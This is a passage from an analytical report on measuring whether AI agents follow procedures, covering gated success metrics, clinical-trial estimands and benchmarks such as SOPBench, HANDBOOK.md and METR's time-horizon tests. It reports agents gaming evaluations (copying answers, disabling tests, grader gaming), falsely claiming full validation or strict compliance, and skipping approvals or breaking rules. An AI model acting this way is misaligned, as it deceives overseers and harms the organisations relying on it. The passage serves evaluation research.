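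An agent's reliability often varies from case to case. On BABA-Bench, 52.5% of Claude Opus 5's runs were clean and successful. If that rate had been the same on every case, all three runs would have been clean and successful on about 14% of the cases (0.525³). The actual figure was 27.7%, which suggests that the agent was reliable on some cases and much less so on others.

Schabert and Peters ran each task only once with each model and method of delivery. Their path consistency score therefore compares different tasks within a domain, and can't show whether an agent would handle the same task the same way twice. The score also depends on how much the procedure branches. In customer service and email handling, only 21% to 37% of runs followed the most common path, because different customers needed different steps. In some procedures without branches, the larger models reached 97% to 100%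 when given one step at a time.

A consistent path can also be consistently wrong. The agent that always skips the approval has perfect path consistency, while the agent that always complies has the lowest in the table. In Schabert and Peters's procedure for detecting referral abuse (the second of two versions), one-step delivery made the three larger models more predictable but less accurate:

| Model | Different paths | Runs both correct and adherent |
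|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 → 4 | 95% → 83% |
| GLM 5 | 8 → 3 | 94% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7 → 2 | 96% → 85% |

An agent that follows a procedure exactly will repeat any mistake the procedure contains, and an agent that misreads a rule the same way each time will be just as consistent. High path consistency makes such errors easier to find, since a rater who reads one run has in effect read most of them, but the rater still has to compare that run with the procedure. Before measuring consistency, the evaluator should treat all the orders that the procedure allows as one path, so that an agent doesn't lose marks for getting the supervisor's approval before the customer's confirmation.

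## Combining fidelity with task success

A refund can be right or wrong, and the run can pass or fail the critical-step gate, so there are four kinds of run to count. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 refunds and gets these results:

| | Correct refund | Wrong refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliant (no important deviation)** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **Important deviation** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
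| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The shop can calculate several rates from these counts, depending on what it wants to know.

| What the shop wants to know | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the refund correct? | Raw success | 80/100 = 80% |
| How often is it correct without an important deviation? | Gated success | 50/100 = 50% |
| When the agent complies, how often is the refund correct? | Success among compliant runs | 50/60 = 83% |
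| When the refund is correct, how often did the agent deviate? | Tainted share of successes | 30/80 = 37.5% |

The success rate among compliant runs doesn't depend on how often the agent complies. An agent that complied in only six of 100 runs and got the refund right in five of those six would also score 83%.

The tainted share can improve because an agent gets worse. If all 30 tainted refunds had gone to the wrong customer, the tainted share would fall from 37.5% to zero. Gated success would stay at 50%, and only raw success would get worse.

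If an evaluator publishes only raw success (80%) and the compliance rate (60%), readers can't determine gated success. It is at most 60%, because only 60 runs were compliant, and at least 40%, because at most 20 of those 60 runs ended in a wrong refund. Publishing the four counts lets readers calculate it exactly.

### Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis

Clinical statisticians face a similar choice when patients don't complete their treatment. An *intention-to-treat* analysis compares all patients by the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who stopped early. A *per-protocol* analysis includes only those who followed the protocol closely enough.

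Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Acupuncture for Poststroke Dysphagia*, plan to do both. Their trial compares two kinds of acupuncture in 100 people who have difficulty swallowing after a stroke. The main analysis will include all 100. The per-protocol analysis will include only those who attend at least 80% of the 14 sessions, take the swallowing test after the last one and have no major deviation that could affect the result.

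Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, apart from chance differences. Dropping patients because of what happened later can undo this, since those who quit one treatment may be sicker than those who quit the other. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* (Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues, 2026) calls the per-protocol set a biased basis for estimating a treatment's effect.

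Raw success resembles an intention-to-treat analysis because it includes every run, and success among compliant runs resembles a per-protocol analysis. The analogy is limited because intention-to-treat analysis protects a randomised comparison, but a single agent's success rate involves no comparison. Raw success measures only how often the agent got the right result on these tasks, and including every run doesn't give it the authority of a randomised trial.

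The analogy works better if the shop randomly assigns refunds to the old and new instructions. Suppose each group has 50 simple and 50 complicated refunds, and the agent gets 45 of the simple ones and 25 of the complicated ones right in both groups, for a raw success rate of 70%. The agent follows the old instructions every time, but it follows the new ones on all the simple refunds and only ten of the complicated ones. It gets five of those ten right.

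If the shop drops the deviating runs, success is 70% with the old instructions and 50/60, or 83%, with the new ones. The new instructions seem 13 points better, although they made the agent less compliant and no more accurate. The agent complied mainly on easy cases, so dropping the other runs removed most of the hard cases.

The same selection can mislead a shop that tests only one agent. The 83% comes mostly from simple orders, so the shop shouldn't expect 83% if it forces the agent to comply on every refund. It could calculate the rate separately for simple and complicated orders and weight each rate by how common that type of order is, which here gives 70%. But this works only if the shop knows what makes a case hard, and ten complicated runs are too few for a reliable rate.

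Including everyone can also mislead when the aim is to show that two treatments are equally good. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and safety of endoscopic cardia constriction ligation with a single-use endoscope*, plan to test whether disposable endoscopes are no worse than reusable ones for treating acid reflux that persists despite medication. Their main analysis is by intention to treat, supported by a per-protocol analysis. If many patients in such a trial abandon their assigned treatment, the groups may have similar results for that reason alone. Likewise, an agent that ignores both sets of instructions will make them look equally good, so the shop should report how often the agent complied with each set.

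### Estimands

ICH, which also wrote the standard definition of a protocol deviation, addressed this problem in E9(R1), an addendum to its statistical guideline finalised in November 2019. FDA published the US version, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, in 2021. Under the addendum, researchers should define a trial's *estimand*, a precise description of the treatment effect they want to estimate, before designing the trial. They specify the treatments, the patients, the outcome and the summary measure, such as a difference in averages.

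They also have to decide how to handle *intercurrent events*. These are events after the start of treatment that affect what the outcome means or whether it exists, such as a patient taking an additional drug or dying. The addendum describes five strategies, which the table applies to the 100 refunds.

| Strategy | A patient takes an additional drug | The agent makes an important deviation | Success in the 100 runs |
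|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use her result anyway | Judge only the refund | 80% |
| Composite | Count the additional drug as a treatment failure | Count the deviation as a failure | 50% |
| Hypothetical | Estimate her result without the drug | Estimate the result if the agent had complied | Between 50% and 90% |
| While on treatment | Use her results up to that point | Judge the run up to the deviation | Requires results for each step |
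| Principal stratum | Study patients who wouldn't need the drug | Study cases in which the agent would comply | Requires repeated runs |

Gated success is the composite strategy. In the addendum's example, where the outcome is success or failure, a patient who stops treatment because of toxicity counts as "another mode of failure". The strategy suits the refund agent because the deviation is part of the conduct the shop wants to judge.

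The hypothetical strategy gives a range because nobody knows how the 40 deviating runs would have ended if the agent had complied. The total would be just the 50 compliant successes if all 40 had failed, and 90 if all had succeeded. The shop can narrow the range by rerunning those cases with a payment tool that blocks unapproved refunds, whereas a clinical trial can't restart a patient's treatment from the same condition. But blocking may make the agent less accurate, as it did for most of the models that Elkoussy and Perez tested.

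The principal stratum strategy differs from dropping the deviating runs, though the two are easy to confuse. The FDA distinguishes patients who *would* have an event under a given treatment from those who *did* have it under the treatment they received. Likewise, an agent may comply by luck in one run of a case where it usually deviates. The shop can run every case several times with each set of instructions to find the cases where the agent nearly always complies with both. It can compare the instructions fairly on those cases, but the result may not apply to the others.

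A trial team can use different strategies for different events, and can ignore a single missed dose if it wouldn't affect what the outcome means. Under the critical-step gate, a missing approval similarly counts as a failure, but a missing case note does not. The evaluator should treat missing data, such as a log that breaks off before the payment, separately and code them as "cannot be judged".

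Statisticians still disagree about which estimands should be reported most prominently. Troxel and colleagues proposed that journals print only treatment-policy results in the main text of an article, and Keene's team replied with the example of PIONEER 1, a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide. In the placebo group, 19.7% of patients took additional glucose-lowering drugs, compared with 4.0% to 9.1% in the semaglutide groups. A treatment-policy analysis therefore compares semaglutide with a placebo group in which many patients took other glucose-lowering drugs. This is useful for predicting what happens after a doctor prescribes semaglutide, but less useful for finding out what the drug itself does.

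Keene and colleagues want journals to print several estimands side by side if each answers an important question. Three of the five work for drug companies, including the maker of semaglutide, and such companies may benefit from estimands that isolate a drug's effect. Their argument is still sound, and it applies to agents. Raw and gated success answer different questions, so both belong in the main results.

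### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

In March 2026, Cao and colleagues published Procedure-Aware Evaluation, a composite measure for agents. It applies four pass-or-fail integrity checks to each run.

| Check | What the judge compares | A refund run that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the rules | The agent refunds an ineligible order |
| Policy faithfulness | The agent's statements about the rules with the rules | The agent invents a fee for returns |
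| Execution consistency | The agent's claims about its actions with its tool calls | The agent says it asked a supervisor but didn't |
| Data faithfulness | The figures the agent reports with the tool results | The agent quotes $630 when the calculator returned $620 |

The gate adds two checks on how the agent treated the customer. The agent has to respect the customer's stated wishes, and it has to answer every direct question or explain why it can't. A run counts as a gated success only if it reaches the right result and passes all six checks. The team left out three other checks, on tone, account identity and personal data, because every model passed them every time.

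The team tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. The last column of the table shows how often a model succeeded on all four attempts, before and after gating.

| Domain and model | Raw success | Gated success | Successes disqualified | All four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% → 24% |
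| Retail, Kimi | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% → 4% |
| Retail, Mistral | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% → 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% → 18% |
| Airline, Kimi | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% → 6% |
| Airline, Mistral | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% → 2% |

In retail, Mistral scores seven points higher than Kimi on raw success but 11 points lower on gated success. Mistral reported data accurately in 59% of its retail runs, compared with 91% for Kimi, and obeyed the policy in 50%, compared with 73%. False alarms by the judge probably don't explain the reversal, since human reviewers confirmed about nine in ten of its findings. In the airline domain, gating does not change the order of the models.

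The reversal might depend on what the gate includes. A shop that cared only about its agent's actions would gate on policy compliance alone. The published rates don't show how often success and compliance coincided, so with that gate Mistral's retail score could be anywhere from 18% to 50% and Kimi's from 34% to 61%, and either model could rank higher.

Each added check also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If each of six checks wrongly failed 2% of clean runs, and the errors were independent, the gate would reject about 11% of clean runs. An evaluator should therefore include only checks for violations that the procedure's owner would refuse to accept.

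GPT-5 could do most of the retail tasks properly. At least one of its four attempts was a gated success on 87% of the tasks, but all four attempts were gated successes on only 24%, so the shop's main problem with this agent would be reliability.

The gated score also doesn't show what went wrong. Among the violations in successful airline runs, the most common type was breaking the policy for GPT-5 (35%), misstating it for Kimi (48%) and misreporting data for Mistral (28%). GPT-5 also repeatedly agreed to do something, got the customer's confirmation and then never made the tool call.

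Raw success can be wrong too. In a few runs, the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action. The agent had no chance to carry out the action, and the benchmark recorded an accidental success. The fault was in the simulator, so the evaluator should fix it and repeat those runs.

### Grading the gate

A binary gate treats all disqualifying violations alike. For example, an agent that ignores a customer's question about another parcel fails just like one that refunds an ineligible order. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a graded gate that weights violations by operational risk, but they don't specify the weights.

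Suppose 20 of the 30 tainted refunds had a late confirmation and 10 had no approval. If the shop gives half credit for a late confirmation and none for a missing approval, the agent scores 50 + (20 × 0.5) = 60 out of 100. An agent with 60 compliant successes and 40 wrong refunds would also score 60, although the shop might view it very differently. Raising the credit for a late confirmation to 80% would raise the first agent's score to 66. Weights are easier to defend if they come from actual costs, such as the average loss on an unapproved refund.

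The shop can avoid weights by reporting how many runs meet each of several increasingly strict standards. Suppose also that the only deviation in 15 of the 50 compliant successes is a missing case note.

| Standard | Runs that meet it |
|---|---|
| The refund is correct | 80 |
| It is also approved, if it needs approval | 70 |
| There is also no other important deviation | 50 |
| There is also no minor deviation | 35 |

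Each number is a count of runs, so it is easy to interpret. Readers who disagree with the shop about late confirmations can use the count of 70 instead of 50. The shop still has to choose the order of the standards, preferably before the runs begin.

### Successes that come from a shortcut

So far we have taken a correct result to mean that the agent did the task, but an agent can also get a correct result by copying the answer. Suppose someone accidentally left the expected refund in each test order. The agent could copy it and still call the calculator, so the run would contain no deviation but wouldn't show that the agent can work out a refund.

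*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool called HackDetect to look for such runs. A model judge checks the record of a finished run for evidence that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the score rewarded this. HackDetect doesn't count a run in which the agent reads a hidden answer file without using it, but it does count one in which a faulty grader gives full marks to an empty submission, even though the agent did nothing clever.

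Some shortcuts look like good work. In one case the team constructed, a speed test used the same inputs for the warm-up and the measurement. The agent stored its answers during the warm-up, so the test timed a lookup instead of the algorithm. Programmers often store results this way, so a rater would have to know how the test worked to see the problem.

The team audited 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks and found a misleading score or a similar fault in 431 (18%). Of these, 331 came from one benchmark, Frontier Science, where agents mostly found the research paper behind a question and copied its solution. Across the other 14 benchmarks, the rate was 5% (100 of 1,891). Neither rate measures how common shortcuts are in general, partly because the team had preselected suspicious runs from five of the benchmarks.

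The Frontier Science figures are more informative, because the team audited every passing run from 960 attempts by two models:

| Model | Attempts | Raw success | Success without a detected shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 480 | 59% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 480 | 44% | 13% |

The true rates in the last column may be lower still, because the judge missed nine of 38 copied solutions in a human-labelled sample. The data can't show how often the agents succeeded when they didn't take a shortcut, because the team didn't count the failed runs in which an agent tried one.

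Shao's team also measures how much a shortcut raises the score by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it. In five selected cases, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a 0-to-1 scale. The 0.45 for Frontier Science is the difference between runs that closely matched the source paper (0.85) and the remaining runs (0.40). Shao and colleagues attribute this difference to access to the answers, but the runs that found the paper may also have differed in other ways. Repeating the same tasks with the paper blocked would provide stronger evidence.

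The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found much lower rates in its own older tests. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* distinguishes *solution contamination*, in which an agent finds information that gives away the answer, from *grader gaming*, in which it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. The table shows the share of all runs that succeeded by cheating.

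| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code only to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server by flooding it instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

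By the same measure, the Frontier Science rate is 331 out of 960, or 34%. The benchmarks and models differ, so this doesn't show that cheating has become more common. CAISI confirmed each successful case by human review but warns that its tool may have missed others. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. For example, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded.

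It isn't always clear whether these agents broke a rule. On SWE-bench, CAISI gave the agents internet access so they could install software, and some used it to read the published fix. Whether that is a deviation depends on their instructions. Hamin and Edelman recommend stating the restrictions in the task prompt, closing loopholes and reviewing records. These practices help prevent and find cheating, but an evaluator still needs a rule for scoring the runs that remain.

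### How to count shortcut runs

The evaluation group METR normally counts cheating as failure. Its definition covers exploiting bugs in the test and using strategies the task disallows. METR (2026) applied this rule to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

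METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
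| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three figures robust. The figure that leaves out cheating runs has a wide interval because excluding them removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats.

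The three estimates measure different quantities, so they aren't a sensitivity analysis as E9(R1) uses the term, which varies the assumptions behind a single estimand. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves by legitimate means when it has the chance to cheat. If METR wants to know what the model could do without cheating, the lowest and highest estimates are rough limits, because the model might have failed all the tasks on which it cheated, or solved them all.

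To compare the options, suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 60 legitimately, passes 20 by using a shortcut, and fails 20 without attempting a shortcut.

| Method | Success rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count shortcuts as failures | 60% | The agent might have solved some of the 20 tasks legitimately |
| Exclude them | 60/80 = 75% | The remaining tasks may be easier |
| Close the shortcut and rerun the tasks | Between 60% and 80%, depending on the reruns | It costs more, and the agent may find another shortcut |
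| Report them both as failures and as successes | 60% and 80% | The range may be too wide to be useful |

Excluding runs where the agent took a shortcut is the hardest option to defend as a main result. If agents take shortcuts mostly on tasks they can't otherwise solve, excluding those runs removes likely failures from the average, so an agent can raise its score by taking more shortcuts.

Rerunning is best for measuring ability, provided the evaluator blocks the shortcut first. Repeating a task until the agent happens not to cheat would bring back the selection problem. The evaluator should also rerun attempts in which the agent tried the shortcut and failed, since the agent may have wasted time it needed for the task. An evaluator comparing agents should have all of them repeat the affected tasks under the same conditions.

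If the evaluator can't close the shortcut, reporting the score both ways at least shows how much the result depends on the scoring rule. When the goal is to judge conduct, as with the refund agent, a prohibited shortcut should count as a failure even if the agent could have completed the task without it. If the shortcut was allowed and only the test was at fault, the evaluator should fix the test and not blame the agent.

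Whichever method evaluators choose, they should keep the original result in the data and label the shortcut separately. Readers who prefer another scoring rule can then recalculate the success rate. The review tool in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* can add this kind of label, an "unintended solution" flag.

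## How well current agents follow procedures

Published scores for following procedures range from below 20% to 100%, depending on the test and the model. In July 2026, Qwen3.7-Plus handled 86% of the banking requests in the SOPBench benchmark with the right checks in the right order. That month, the best model completed only 36% of the office tasks in the HANDBOOK.md benchmark without a mistake. To interpret either score, readers need to know what the agent had to do and what counted as a failure.

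Most agent benchmarks can't measure how well agents follow procedures. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) used a language model to classify over 1,300 papers. The model identified 518 of them as agent benchmarks and labelled 22.6% of those "process-based", meaning that their tasks consist of subtasks that depend on one another. A benchmark can fit that definition and still score only the final result. The model also applied this label too often. In a sample that people labelled as well, it marked 27.3% of the papers as process-based, compared with 8.8% for the human labellers. The share of agent benchmarks with interdependent subtasks is therefore probably well below 22.6%, and the share that score how the agent carried out those subtasks is presumably smaller still.

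### Customer service

SOPBench covers requests such as scheduling a driving test. Before acting, the agent has to use tools to check conditions, such as whether the customer is old enough, is eligible for the test and has asked for a valid time. Li and colleagues generated the cases by varying which conditions hold, so the agent should grant some requests and refuse others.

A separate program contains the same rules as code and works out what should happen. A run passes only if it meets three requirements:

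- The agent never performed a service whose conditions were unmet.
- The final database matches the one that the program produced.
- Every service came after the checks it depends on.

The last requirement uses a graph that links each service to its checks, and some checks to earlier ones. An agent that correctly guesses that the customer is eligible, without checking, would fail this requirement but pass the other two. Readers also need separate pass rates for permitted and forbidden requests. A forbidden request should leave the database unchanged, so an agent that refused everyone would leave the database correct in every forbidden case.

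The first version had 663 tasks in five domains. In early 2025, GPT-4o passed 69% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49%. The team tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only on healthcare because of its cost. It passed 92% of those tasks, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. Complicated conditions and persuasive users lowered the pass rates, to as little as 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in healthcare.

The current version, by Li (2025) and ten co-authors, has over 900 cases in seven domains, with 167 tools. In July 2026, Yu and colleagues ran six newer models on SOPBench for *Compile, Then Page*, and the 86% for banking comes from this test. Rewriting the procedures as pseudo-code did not significantly hurt any of the six models' performance, and it helped most where a model had done badly with the original text. They also tried a program that shows the agent only the active part of the procedure, but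 whether this helped depended on how capable the model was.

SOPBench tests only part of customer service, so an 86% pass rate on it doesn't mean that agents have nearly mastered the job. Each customer requests a single service, and the checker looks only at tool calls and the database. Agents did much worse on CXBench, where the rules also cover what the agent tells the customer.

### Industrial procedures

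SOP-Bench has a similar name but scores only the final answer, so an agent can succeed even if it skipped some of the steps. Nandi and colleagues had a language model write procedures for ten kinds of work, such as classifying dangerous goods and inspecting aircraft, and human experts checked them. They then made some of the procedures harder by adding irrelevant detail and tools that closely resemble the right ones. The benchmark has about 1,800 tasks.

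In the original tests, an agent that only issued tool calls succeeded on 27% of tasks on average, while one that alternated between written reasoning and actions succeeded on 48%. When agents had many more tools than they needed, they called a wrong one nearly every time. These scores are out of date, since DeepSeek V3.2 got 83% of tasks right in 2026 when Schabert and Peters gave it their clearer procedures.

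*SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang et al., 2025) tests models on 397 tasks based on real procedures from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. The tasks come from 23 business scenarios, such as handling complaints and confirming restaurant bookings. The model reads a procedure and a conversation, then gives one structured answer. Because it doesn't call tools over many steps, the benchmark tests whether a model can find the right branch of the procedure, but not whether an agent would carry it out.

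SOP-Maze scores overstate how often models get tasks right, because a wrong answer in the right format still earns 0.2 points. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, scored 46 out of 100 but got only 132 of the 397 tasks right (33%). SOP-Maze also uses inputs that had caused trouble for Meituan's own staff, so 33% is not the success rate on ordinary cases.

Some of the procedures are deep, with long chains of decisions, and others are wide, with at most three levels but often more than ten options at each. DeepSeek scored 64 on the deep procedures and 32 on the wide ones. Excluding the points for format, it answered roughly 55% and 15% correctly. The scenarios also differ in subject, so width may not explain the whole difference.

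The most common error was "route blindness", in which the model takes a wrong branch or jumps ahead. It affected 151 of the 227 wrong but correctly formatted answers from Claude Opus 4. In deep procedures, models often skipped a step because they wrongly treated the next step's conditions as already met. They also had trouble with exceptions. For example, when a procedure gave step 9 priority over step 3 and both applied, they tended to choose step 3.

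Models also frequently misread the conversation. One customer threatened to file a complaint and later said, "I'll let it slide this time", but models still recorded a complaint. A refund agent could also miss that a customer had changed her mind after confirming. The published version by Wang and colleagues divides the same 397 tasks into 3,422 subtasks, which should make it easier to see where an answer goes wrong.

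### Long company handbooks

The refund procedure has four sentences, but many employees work under much longer handbooks. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can follow them. The benchmark, made by the data company Surge AI, has 65 tasks in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. The agent gets a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, a folder of files, simulated office software including email and chat, and a short request, such as to deal with the day's unread emails. Each task changes details of the handbook, such as who can approve a dismissal, so an agent can't rely on having seen a similar handbook.

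Programs check 824 criteria, about 13 per task. Around 72% require that something happened, and the rest require that something forbidden didn't happen. For example, after one scheduling task the calendar must contain exactly 286 events: the 283 that were already there and three new interviews. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

The programs inspect only the final state of the files and services. This catches many forbidden actions. For example, an email that the agent shouldn't have sent will still be in the mailbox. But an agent that skips a check required by the procedure can still pass if the check would have succeeded. The score therefore measures more than task success, but it doesn't fully measure how faithfully the agent followed the procedure.

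In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed 36.2% of its runs, and the best model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%. By November, according to the leaderboards on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 52.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 (47.7%), Claude Fable 5.1 (47.1%), Grok 4.7 (44%) and Gemini 4 Argon (36.6%).

Panavas and colleagues read failed runs from the earlier models and found four recurring patterns:

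| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent obeyed someone without authority | Only two named people could authorise a dismissal. GPT-5.5 processed one on the orders of a vice-president who was neither |
| It made a check and then ignored the result | Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had approved a $7,500 expense, mistook the junior analyst who had spent the money for the finance controller, and cleared it |
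| It skipped a check and assumed success | Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a lab result that it never opened and that was a day too old |
| It reported compliance regardless | The same Gemini run ended with a claim to have followed the procedure "strictly" |

GPT-5.5 made the same mistake in all three runs of the dismissal task that Surge AI describes in its launch post. In one run, it searched for the written authorisation, found none and went ahead. An agent that behaved this way in the shop would look for the supervisor's approval, see that it was missing and pay the $620 anyway. Surge AI doesn't say how often each pattern occurred, so its examples don't show which problem is most common.

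Many failed runs missed only one criterion. If a run can miss one criterion and still pass, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rises from 22% to about 46%, and GPT-5.5's from 21.5% to about 32%. Panavas and colleagues object that the missed criterion is often an important control, such as an approval, so a measure that fails any run that misses a critical criterion would be more useful than either score.

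Asking a model to reason for longer made little difference. It raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 3 points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7 points. Each score comes from 260 runs, so 3 points is about eight runs, and differences this small could be due to chance.

### Legal standards and business pressure

An agent's instructions may also conflict with a rule. In August 2026, the Aithos Foundation published *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a study of agents in simulated European businesses. The agents' instructions required them to do something that EU law forbids in that situation, such as hiding from a receptionist that the caller is an AI. A run counted as compliant if the agent didn't take the illegal action. A panel of language models judged the runs, and the team corrected the judges' errors after checking the legal findings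 with a compliance lawyer.

When nobody mentioned the law, the models complied in 31% of runs on average. Average compliance rose to 44% when the models were told which country's rules applied and given the text of the law and examples of the breaches to avoid. The best model reached about 70%, and no open-weight model exceeded 39%.

As a commenter pointed out, the business in this test tells the agent to obey the law and also orders it to do something illegal. The 44% therefore shows how often agents followed the instruction to obey the law over the conflicting order, not how often they break the law on their own initiative. Such contradictions do occur, for instance when legal and marketing departments each write part of the instructions. But a business that noticed the contradiction could remove the illegal order, so the study's statement that "deployers cannot instruct their way to compliance"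 is too broad. The results are a good reason for a procedure to state which instruction takes priority.

The foundation also checked whether 16 models did things that their developers' usage policies prohibit. The share of runs in which they did ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. These figures are less reliable because no lawyer checked them and most of the policies are rules for customers, not descriptions of how the model should behave.

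Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, studied a milder conflict, between a rule and a lower price. An agent in a company's chat system had to recommend one of five suppliers of printer toner. The cheapest cost $2,800, and the cheapest with a required environmental certificate cost $5,200 and took longer to deliver. The agent's instructions told it to watch costs and also described a state regulation, whose wording and penalties varied. The team counted any recommendation of a certified supplier as compliant. Here are the results for six of the 12 models:

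| Model | Certificate required, no fine mentioned | Certificate required, small fine | Certificate optional, large fine | Regulation "covering" the purchase, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 79% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 18% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 48% | 32% |
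| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 27% | 19% |

Only the two columns with a required certificate clearly measure whether agents obey a rule. The "covering" wording leaves out what the regulation requires, and the optional wording lets the agent use any supplier. Okamoto and colleagues report overall compliance rates between 43.5% and 89.5%, but these appear to mix the different wordings, so they are hard to interpret as rates of rule-breaking.

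The comparison between the two columns with a required certificate is more useful. The small fine was $2,400, equal to the difference in price, and the agent learned that an audit was unlikely. With this information, Gemini 3 Flash mostly treated the rule as a cost the company could choose to pay. Economists have seen the same effect in people. When a daycare centre introduced fines for late pickups, more parents came late. Okamoto and colleagues write that information about penalties reduced compliance in every model, but in this comparison five of the 12 models stayed at 100%.

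Requests from managers and pressure from employees also led to many violations. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, so it had rarely overlooked the rule. In the terms used for patients who don't take their medicine, this looks more like "intelligent" than "unwitting" non-adherence. But each run was a single recommendation, so the study tests how a model weighs a rule, not whether it can follow a long procedure.

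### Research work

When an agent reproduces a published experiment, the paper's method is the procedure. *Beyond Execution* presents ABE-Ralph, a system that runs such reproductions and audits them. Before a run, it lists the original paper's requirements, including the dataset, the essential parts of the model, the comparisons and the measurements. Afterwards, it checks the numbers, the logic of the experiment and the structure of the code.

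The system carried out 30 reproductions in 12 areas of machine learning. It reports that 93% of them executed robustly, but only 13 (43%) were free of the failures it looked for. The other 17 had one or more:

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early but claimed full validation | 16 | The agent tested one of three required configurations |
| Changed the experiment without saying so | 6 | It couldn't download a pretrained model, so it trained one from scratch |
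| Replaced the method with something trivial | 5 | It looked up exact matches instead of generating answers |
| Ran at too small a scale, which reversed the conclusion | 4 | Simple models beat the one that the paper had found superior |
| Saved correct results under the wrong names | 2 | An automatic check couldn't find the scores |

The last row is a formatting error that doesn't affect the science. The first three are much more serious, because a reader of the final report would have no reason to doubt the result. Limited computing power caused many of the early stops, and in those cases the agent's real fault was claiming it had finished. The main results include no human check of the audit, so its error rate is unknown.

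*Beyond Execution* also compares ABE-Ralph with other systems given equivalent instructions. ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 out of 100 overall, ahead of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code (51.0) and GPT-4o without an agent harness (30.8). The overall score includes things like how often the code crashed, so it isn't a measure of fidelity. On the part that measures how well the work matched the original method, ABE-Ralph scored 90 and Claude Code 78. RIDAR, the study of research integrity, used different tasks and rules and also found that misdescribed work was the most common violation.

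### Why the figures differ so much

| Test | Does the procedure conflict with the request? | Length of the procedure | What the score covers | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench, banking | When the agent should refuse | Conditions for one service | Final state and order of checks | 86% |
| SOP-Bench | Rarely | About 650 to 4,500 tokens | Final answer | 83%, with clearer procedures |
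| SOP-Maze | Rarely | About 5,000 tokens | One answer | 33%, with 2025 models |
| HANDBOOK.md | In some tasks | About 8,000 to 79,000 tokens | Final state, including forbidden changes | 52% |
| Aithos's legal scenarios | Always | Statutes and examples | Conduct | 44% on average, 70% at best |
| Toner purchase | The rule makes the purchase dearer | One sentence | One recommendation | 83–100% with a plain requirement |
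| ABE-Ralph | When computing power runs short | The method of a research paper | Conduct and results | 43% |

(A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, on average a little shorter than an English word.)

The tests differ in too many ways for the table to show which feature matters most. Comparisons within a single study are better evidence.

*Conflict with the goal.* The toner study suggests that a conflict between a rule and the agent's goal doesn't necessarily cause violations by itself. The certified supplier was always much more expensive, yet 10 of the 12 models followed a plain requirement every time. Compliance fell when the agent also had a reason to think that breaking the rule was acceptable or would have little consequence.

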